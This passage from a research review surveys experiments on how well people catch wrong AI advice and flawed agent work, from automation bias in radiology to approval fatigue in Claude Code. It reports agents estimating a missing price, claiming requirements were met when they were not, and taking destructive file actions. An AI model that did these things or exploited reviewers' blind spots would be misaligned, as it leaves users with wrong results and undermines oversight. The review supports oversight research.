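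Someone searching a cluttered image has to decide when to stop, whereas a reviewer might read a plan line by line however rare faults are. But reviewers also choose how long to spend on a plan, and months of sound proposals would very likely make them quicker. Hit rates from experiments with many planted faults are therefore probably higher than reviewers would achieve in ordinary use.

### Mammograms with planted wrong ratings

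The best evidence that experience helps comes from breast radiology. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale, which runs from clearly normal to very likely cancer. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine and gives the results by experience.

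| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate. When it was wrong, the very experienced group was correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still wrong more often than right. The moderately experienced group did hardly better than the inexperienced group, which suggests that protection against wrong advice develops late in a career, although the groups were small.

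The figures compare wrong advice with right advice and include no readings without advice. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing the help of correct ratings, and part from some of the 12 mammograms being hard. A wrong rating also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps. An AI that is wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms is much worse than one a hospital would buy. Wolfe's results suggest that radiologists who saw a wrong rating only once a week might do worse than those in this experiment.

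### Heart sounds and an AI that got steadily worse

The radiologists in Dratsch's study had to notice that a particular piece of advice was wrong. An overseer may also have to notice that a previously reliable AI has become unreliable. This can happen without warning, for example when a hospital changes its equipment and the new recordings no longer resemble the ones the AI was trained on.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice when an AI's accuracy fell. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. The researchers call all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. The researchers wrote its recommendations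 themselves, making 90% correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

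Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Each recording was either normal or abnormal, and the AI was wrong every time in the last block, so accuracy there equals the hit rate, the share of faulty recommendations that participants rejected. Always doing the opposite of what the AI recommended would have given a perfect score. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline. Nearly two-thirds didn't report one, even though the question hinted at it.

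Participants were not told whether an answer was right, but they could compare the AI's answers with what they heard in the recordings. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of the time alone and makes mistakes on different recordings from the AI. That doctor would have disagreed with a 96% accurate AI on about 9 of the 40 recordings. With the AI used in the experiment, the doctor would have disagreed on about 20, including 8 of the last 10. Even among the 24 participants who recorded their own answer first, only three mentioned the AI's decline unprompted.

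On any single recording, the experts had good reason to defer to the AI. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, the odds are six to one that the AI is correct. Someone can detect the mistake only by counting the disagreements and asking whether an AI that accurate would produce so many. Most people take careful review to mean checking each recommendation on its merits, which doesn't include this step.

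The participants seem to have taken the disagreements as evidence against themselves. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, the accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same from block to block, but confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's stated accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgment before they questioned the AI's. Tiredness over 40 recordings could also have lowered their confidence. But the suggested explanation fits the data/frame theory well. If the frame is that the AI is excellent, a doctor can explain away each disagreement by deciding that they misheard.

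The researchers had expected people who judged first to resist the bad advice better. In the last block, those people were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The people who judged first sometimes changed their answer to match the AI's, and in that block every such change replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The gap between the groups is only about 1.7 times its standard error and could well be chance, so it is safer to conclude that judging first didn't help here than that it did harm. Other experiments have tested judging first as a general remedy, with different results.

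Participants also rejected correct advice. In the first block, the AI was right on 90% of the recordings and the participants, with its help, on 81%, so they must sometimes have overruled it when it was correct. In the last block they rejected too little bad advice. A more suspicious group would have done better in that block but probably worse in the first.

Everyone in the study went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline, although it didn't lower the accuracy of the answers people gave before seeing the AI's. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which had more effect. Doctors on a ward might notice a malfunction sooner because they would have other information about the patient, but they are also busier, and few real malfunctions would be as blatant as this one.

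### How much experience helped

These experiments disagree about the value of experience.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of experience on resisting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Flight planner | 30 airline pilots | No apparent relation with flying hours |
| Mammograms | 27 radiologists | Correct ratings rose from 20% to 46% |
| Heart sounds | 48 doctors and final-year students | None found |

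The disagreement may be partly due to the samples. The pilots had between 1,200 and 28,000 flight hours, but with ten pilots per version, only a very strong relation with experience would have shown up. The heart sound study tested experience even less well. Nearly half of its participants had no professional experience, only 11 of the 48 were experienced physicians, and they came from many specialties, most of which involve less listening to hearts than cardiology does. The study shows that a medical education isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about what a cardiologist with twenty years of practice would do.

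Years of experience are also a poor measure of skill. An airline pilot can fly thousands of hours and rarely have to compare two routes around a line of storms. Radiologists who specialise in breast images rate mammograms every day and can often learn from a later biopsy whether they were right, so their work meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition quite well.

But the tasks probably explain some of the difference. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching an AI's errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on how capable the overseer is. An experienced radiologist can detect a wrong mammogram rating because the evidence is in the image and they have learned to judge it. The pilots were given a route that looked fine as long as the forecast held, and they had to remember to ask whether it would. In the heart sound study, overseers could not tell from any single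 recommendation that the AI had broken down. If this explanation is right, experience helps most when the wrong advice looks wrong to an expert, and less when the expert has to question something without a visible cue or add up small disagreements over time.

None of these studies measured experience with the machine itself. The pilots had about an hour and a half of training on the flight planner. A pilot who had used it for a year and had seen it send several flights towards storms that then grew might have been suspicious of every route near a storm. That pilot would know which assumption the program always makes, and could check it without being especially skilled at judging weather.

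## Experiments in which people reviewed the work of AI agents

In the experiments described so far, people judged one piece of machine advice at a time, such as a route or a rating. An AI agent delivers a result that may depend on dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the result wrong. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people find such mistakes. Most of these experiments are small, but some followed the reviewers closely enough to show where a review went wrong.

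### The price of an aquarium ticket

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts work, watch or take over the browser, and read a trace with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

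In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might at work. One task was to work out how much a family with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits a year. Ten of the twelve results were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants in those runs noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

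The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed this. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching the browser at the right moment. Nobody discovered the assumption by reviewing the trace.

The agent's assumption about where the family lived would have been hard to discover from a list of steps. The aquarium's website shows resident prices only to visitors who tick a box, and the agent didn't tick it. Leaving a box unticked isn't a step, so the list gives the reviewer no reason to think about it. On the website of the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently made the opposite assumption. Its assumption seems to have depended on the layout of the web page.

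The count of ten wrong results mostly excludes this problem, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else. Ticket prices also varied by day. Of the three participants who dealt with this, one wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one the weekend price. The right choice depended on when the family meant to go, so expertise in aquarium tickets couldn't have settled it.

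Participants did better on the other tasks, with one wrong result in nine attempts at ordering a pizza and five in ten at collecting recipes. In the wrong pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart, but the cart held only two. Other participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

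These figures describe what a person and an agent achieved together, so they aren't hit rates. Some participants may have failed because the agent couldn't do what they asked. For example, both people who noticed the residency assumption asked for resident prices, but the agent never managed to supply them.

### How a reasonable process misled reviewers

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people, eight of whom had been in the first study, to judge the answers from finished runs. Participants could call an answer correct or incorrect, or say they had too little information. The researchers accepted this last response as right for some tasks.

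| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text about the result, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification's seemingly clear lead rests on few judgments, since the three percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23. Each summary also came with its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People spent the most time with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, which could also explain some of the difference.

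When explaining why they accepted wrong answers, six of the 12 participants said at some point that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct.

Reviewing the agent's process is a natural way to judge its work, and it sometimes revealed a missing step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child, as the task required. But a plan to look up the youth price and multiply it by the number of visits is sound even if the agent makes up the price. Successful and failed runs often follow the same plan, so the quality of the plan is little help in distinguishing them. The flowchart probably made this worse because it showed the plan clearly but very little of the execution.

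Supporting evidence could mislead people in a similar way. Another participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for "all the criteria that I can think of". Such a review covers only the assumptions the reviewer thinks of, and most people hadn't thought of the family's state of residence.

### A display that lists the agent's assumptions

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found out whether it was met, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. A list of assumptions appeared below the requirements, with links to the relevant screenshots and text. In one task, the list showed that the agent had used the most common breed of dog when others were possible.

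Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the list and four with the ordinary trace. Half the runs had ended in a wrong answer. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 (77%) with the list.

This small gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published averages imply that participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the list, but rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display.

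The list cut the average time participants took to correctly reject an answer from 271 seconds to 230. But participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With the new display, they were slightly more confident in these answers than in the right answers they accepted, and clearly more confident than in their correct rejections.

The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. Real software could easily show the same false ticks if it built its checklist from the agent's own record. Some participants also judged the list the way others had judged the process. One checked that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, then accepted the result. Many checked the arithmetic carefully but missed an error elsewhere.

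This study probably underestimates the value of listing assumptions. Participants had to imagine that they had asked the questions, so they had no facts of their own to compare with the list. A family from Seattle would know at once that the assumption "the user is not a resident" was false, but someone judging a stranger's question can only consider whether it sounds plausible. Several participants said that the assumptions would be more useful to them in everyday life. The list helps people with the first step of tracking, knowing what the decision depends on, but participants had little of the personal knowledge they would need for the remaining steps.

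However, people wrote these lists by hand, and software might leave out the assumption that matters. A short list could then falsely reassure the reader. Two participants worried that details were missing when they saw few or no assumptions. The study is also too small to settle the matter. Its confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero.

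An independent experiment had a similar result. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a display that collects the web pages an agent relied on and keeps the filters and search terms the agent used. Fourteen people checked eight answers each and corrected them if necessary. On the tasks they got right, the display cut the average time from 168 to 130 seconds. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 17 of 28 cases with an ordinary display and 19 of 28 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

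Faster review is useful because people who find checking tedious will often skip it. Greater confidence is less desirable when reviewers don't catch more errors, especially if the organisation treats that confidence as a reason to let the agent do more.

### Faulty code that passed its checks

Most of these experiments show whether reviewers caught an error, but not how far those who missed it got towards finding it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded enough to find out in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't reveal. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and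 question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent had to write a program that adds up each member's approved charges and subtracts refunds. Its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't have revealed the error, and neither would a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the total should be zero and the code gave a different number.

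The researchers classified what participants did in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked for a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Resolved the defect, by this or any other route | 28 |

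Participants failed to resolve 43 defects. In 6 cases they relied on the compulsory checks alone, and in 23 their extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 5 they tested for a plausible risk, but the wrong one. In another 5 they misread evidence that exposed the defect, and in 4 they recognised the defect but couldn't fix it.

Two-thirds of the failures happened before the participant had tested anything specific. People who obtained the right evidence usually understood it. The trainee nurse who turned up the incubator had the evidence but misread it, though a cold baby is much harder to interpret than a nonzero balance that should be zero.

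Every participant had read that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, and the pilots who used the flight planner knew that forecasts can be wrong. A general warning doesn't seem enough to make people ask a specific question, such as what happens to a refund. One participant who did ask a specific question noticed that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior", tested that behavior, and found the defect.

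More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers still only 57%. The exact rates are unreliable because participants rated their own skill and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the direction is plausible. Experience with AI agents showed no such relation, so knowing how to program seems to have mattered more than being used to delegating programming.

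Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had left a defect in place. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they did so. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. Thoroughness ratings are only useful when compared with the same person's usual rating, because some people rate themselves as thorough however carefully they check.

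They also spent nearly twice as long on the defects they resolved, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. That time includes fixing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't by itself show that taking more time leads people to find defects.

The results suggest that people can become more alert. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. They resolved 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often in the second half, but they tested for more relevant risks and were better at recognising what they found. Practice may explain some of the improvement, as may the suspicion that the researchers were setting traps, which one participant mentioned. Programmers at work get such feedback less often and much later.

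The other result is that participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. This may mean that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success is enough to relax them again. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right, because the 11 cases came from six people and, overall, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

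Success varied widely by task. Participants resolved the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases. In another task, the program had to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but the agent's version also merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Only 1 of 12 participants resolved that defect, though average confidence was only slightly lower, at 4.1 compared with 4.5. The overall rate of 39% is therefore an average over six particular defects, and a different six could have produced 20% or 60%.

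### Programmers judging a single line

Because reading an agent's code takes so long, some researchers propose that programmers review something shorter, such as assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result doesn't meet a given condition. If an AI writes the assertions, a person can in principle check those and let the computer check the program against them.

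In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, reviewed short functions that worked correctly, each with an assertion written by an AI. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. In this report's terms, the hit rate was 49% and the false alarm rate was 26%, giving a d′ of about 0.6, which means they could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, but not well. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly.

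The most deceptive assertion checked a function that returns the items two lists have in common, listing each item once. The assertion built its own list of common items and compared it with the function's output, but it kept duplicates. It was therefore correct only on the assumption that no shared item appeared twice in the first list, and it raised a false error when one did. To notice this, a reader has to imagine a list with such a repeat. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted that one.

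Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. Most began with the plain-English description, and they often compared it with the assertion piece by piece, which works well if a requirement is missing altogether. An input that would make the assertion fail is much stronger evidence, but people used such examples mainly to confirm that an assertion was wrong when they already suspected it. Klein and colleagues described the same pattern in their interviews, where only people who were already worried could see some signs of trouble.

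Plain-language explanations didn't help programmers overall. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with a complete comment and more confident than with no comment. An agent's summary that omits an assumption may well affect its reader the same way.

Unlike the silent-defect study, this one found no evidence that experience or skill in Python predicted accuracy. It had more participants, so its result deserves some weight. But even professionals rarely have to judge logical conditions just by reading them, so years of programming may give them little practice at it. In the silent-defect study, by contrast, participants could run the code on their own examples, and programmers learn on the job which examples to try.

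### Taking part in the plan

If people don't think about the assumptions behind finished work, involving them earlier might help. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online workers and a simulated assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, correct the steps during execution, do both, or do neither. Three of the six initial plans had flaws.

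People who could edit a plan were no better at judging whether to trust it, although the researchers had expected them to be. The figures are clearest for the 127 people who saw the plans but couldn't edit them. On average, they distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so their d′ was zero.

This result slightly understates the participants' judgment. Two of the flawed plans often worked anyway, and the fully automatic assistant succeeded 78% of the time with one of them, so trusting that plan was reasonable. But the third plan never worked unless someone changed it. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet fewer than one in six of the participants who couldn't edit the plan distrusted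 it.

Among people who could edit the plan, the rate of correct results rose from zero to about 11%. But on an alarm-setting task where the plan was already sound, the rate fell from 92% to 78% when people could change it. An organisation that counts only the faults its reviewers fix would miss the errors they introduce.

Supervising the execution helped more, but most participants still ended up with a wrong result. The assistant had a sound plan for a trip to Japan but tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 22% of the people who could correct its steps got a correct result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't. Participants also found being involved more demanding and were less confident in the results. This drop in confidence was more justified than the rise that came with the list of assumptions.

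These results suggest that someone who approves a whole plan is less likely to catch an assumption that is false from the outset than it seemed earlier, at least when the plan is neatly written and the assumption concerns how the agent works. However, the participants were planning imaginary trips for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result, and people check a plan more carefully when it involves spending their own money.

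### Small samples, short tasks and real experts

In a study with 12 or 14 participants, one careful person can noticeably shift a percentage. The samples of 36, 86 and 248 are better, and the next section covers a trial with 1,053 people. But more participants don't make up for having few tasks. The silent-defect study would have needed many more defects to estimate how often people miss defects in general.

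The tasks were also short. Reviewers had about five minutes to check a finished web search, or only a single function to check. Agents now often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and that work has more steps at which an assumption could go unnoticed. Real users have some advantages over these participants, since they know what they want and may spend a week with the result. On balance, long tasks are probably harder to review, but none of these experiments tested that.

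The agents were old, but this matters less because the researchers deliberately selected or planted the errors. The experiments therefore measure how well people detect errors, not how often agents make them. The online workers used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, and the assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Today's models are far better, and a current agent might well find the youth price or ask where the family lives. Better agents will probably make fewer and subtler mistakes. In most of these experiments, about half of the work was faulty, so reviewers of current agents would probably catch a smaller share of the errors, as the luggage searches suggest.

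The most serious objection is that few participants were experts in what they were judging. Office workers checked ticket prices, and online workers checked travel plans. The skill difference in the silent-defect study is some reason to expect specialists to notice more, but two other studies show that specialists also miss a great deal.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the ratings that a panel of three AI agents had given to teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, ranging from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even when they had recognised that something was wrong with it.

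*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each had proposed the research questions and published in the field. They knew that some claims were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of these claims were unsupported, so the specialists must have misjudged between about a quarter and a half of the unsupported ones.

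In further rounds, AI checkers challenged the existing verdicts and presented evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same claims again, but it is also consistent with the silent-defect study, where people usually recognised a defect once they had the right evidence. Checking a claim against a whole scientific literature can take hours, and these specialists seem to have been much better at weighing evidence than at finding it in the time they had.

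## Approval records, a large trial and interviews from AI agents in use

The specialists who checked research reports knew that checking was their job, but people who approve an agent's actions at work are usually trying to finish something else, and the request interrupts them. Coding agents now have enough users that companies can count how people respond to these requests and researchers can ask them why.

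### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, each of which asks about a single action, such as running a command. When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated check would take over most of the approving by default. The check is an AI model that allows actions it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky.

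Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that review was careless. The 97% also excludes every request that users had chosen not to see. By June 2026, almost half of the users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, as Grigorev's did.

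### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the check, describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Developers describe the same thing in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". In the survey, a third of those asked said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. People don't like admitting this, so the true shares are probably higher.

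Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers separately about the code an agent writes and the actions it asks to take. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code afterwards can't replace checking the action, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

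Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This is probably because enthusiasts hear about more problems and also approve more actions without close review, rather than because hearing about problems makes people careless. Still, the result fits the silent-defect study, where a general warning often wasn't enough.

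Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for even an alert reader to spot a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Because the paper examined only reports of incidents, it can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

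### One dangerous command

To compare people with its automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

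The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). The testers did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

This decline may come from fatigue or from learning. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and people searching luggage images likewise miss targets more often when targets are rare. A break would help with fatigue but wouldn't change that expectation. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

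Two reviewers are much better than one only if they miss different things. Anthropic reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. If people and the check had failed independently, people would have blocked 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. A shortfall this large would rarely arise by chance, so the commands the check missed were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous. However, if Anthropic used only a few different commands, most of the 116 could be copies of one or two, and other commands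 might produce a different overlap.

Anthropic was defending a change to its product, and the dangers it chose may be ones its check handles well. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions with Anthropic employees, the check missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it doesn't catch danger by refusing everything. Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for the testers. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, about the rate at which Claude Code users refuse all prompts, their d′ would be roughly 0.8, not far above the d′ of the programmers who judged assertions.

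The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had none of the private knowledge that an owner could add. Some may have approved the command knowingly, because destroying a practice environment does little harm. In most of the earlier misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Only users know whether they agreed, so people working on their own projects might catch more than 6 in 116 of the check's misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

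Finally, the trial tested attention more than knowledge of a hidden assumption, because a tester only had to read the line and think about it. The trial is strong evidence that people often don't read prompts properly, but Grigorev did read the proposal to use "destroy" and still lost his database.

An experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, is consistent with the trial. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded what the agent was supposed to do.

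Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the check. But users mostly chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode would look safer than it was.

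### Why people reject plans

The 39% rejection rate is encouraging because people aren't approving every plan an agent proposes, but it doesn't show how often they notice a false assumption. Developers often reject a plan just to edit it. They may prefer another approach, or realise on reading the plan that they explained the task badly. If 10 plans in 100 rested on a false assumption, the 39 rejected plans could include all 10, or only the 4 or so that would be caught by rejecting plans at random.

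When developers step in during a run, they seem to be comparing the agent's work mainly with what they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Because developers know their own wishes best, they should be fairly good at catching false assumptions about them. Comparing the work with those wishes helps much less when the assumption is about something else, such as which database is connected.

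Plans are also easier to review than single actions because they come less often and usually tell the reader more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes most approval prompts in current products as a raw command on a single line. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore isn't a measure of how much better people would review actions if they tried harder. Still, *Waypoint* (2026) points out that a coding agent's plan can contain many assumptions without any indication of which ones need the developer's attention.

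Many assumptions arise only after the plan is approved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to work out who had made each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent's choice to unpack Grigorev's old archive was a decision about how to do the task. At that stage, a user can catch a false assumption only by noticing it in the prompts that people almost always approve, watching the run, or checking the result.

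### Four shortcuts in reviewing finished work

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee agents. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and all but one used agents several times a week. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers first asked the developers what oversight meant to them, then how they worked with agents, spotted mistakes and dealt with difficulties.

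The developers set limits in advance, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed its finished work, but rarely watched it while it ran. They had developed four shortcuts for the final review. Each saves time by relying on an assumption of the reviewer's own, in addition to those the agent has made.

| Shortcut | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by its plan | The agent did what the plan described |
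| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests cover everything that matters |
| Skim the results and summaries | Serious problems are visible at a glance |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar material | The agent knows the material |

One developer looked only at the plan and the final result, saying, "I don't care what it does in between." The aquarium task showed how this approach can fail, and the silent-defect study showed that relying on passing tests can fail too. Another developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code.

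A third developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and was more confident when they agreed. This is a good way to catch a mistake that only one of them makes. But both agents may well make the same mistake if the prompt leaves out a fact they need. For example, if it doesn't mention that a dinner guest is allergic to seafood, both may recommend a seafood restaurant.

Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping, but decided they were both, and called them imperfect but necessary for a good enough review. That seems fair, since a developer who understood every step of every run would save little time by using an agent, although a shortcut feels the same to the developer whether it works or fails.

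Some developers reviewed the agent's work more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read every line because colleagues depended on knowing exactly how the code worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they oversaw agents more closely when the work was important or risky. Yet in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers on safety-critical systems were more likely than other developers to report approving actions without close review, for six of the seven types of action. The two surveys reached different people and asked different questions, but organisations shouldn't count on high stakes alone to produce careful review.

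The interviews are also somewhat dated. Participants gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to check the result without watching the work. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Like Klein's interviews, these can't show how many faults went unnoticed.

### Records of experienced users

If experience taught people to notice failed assumptions, their use of agents might show it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier set of Anthropic's records, in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

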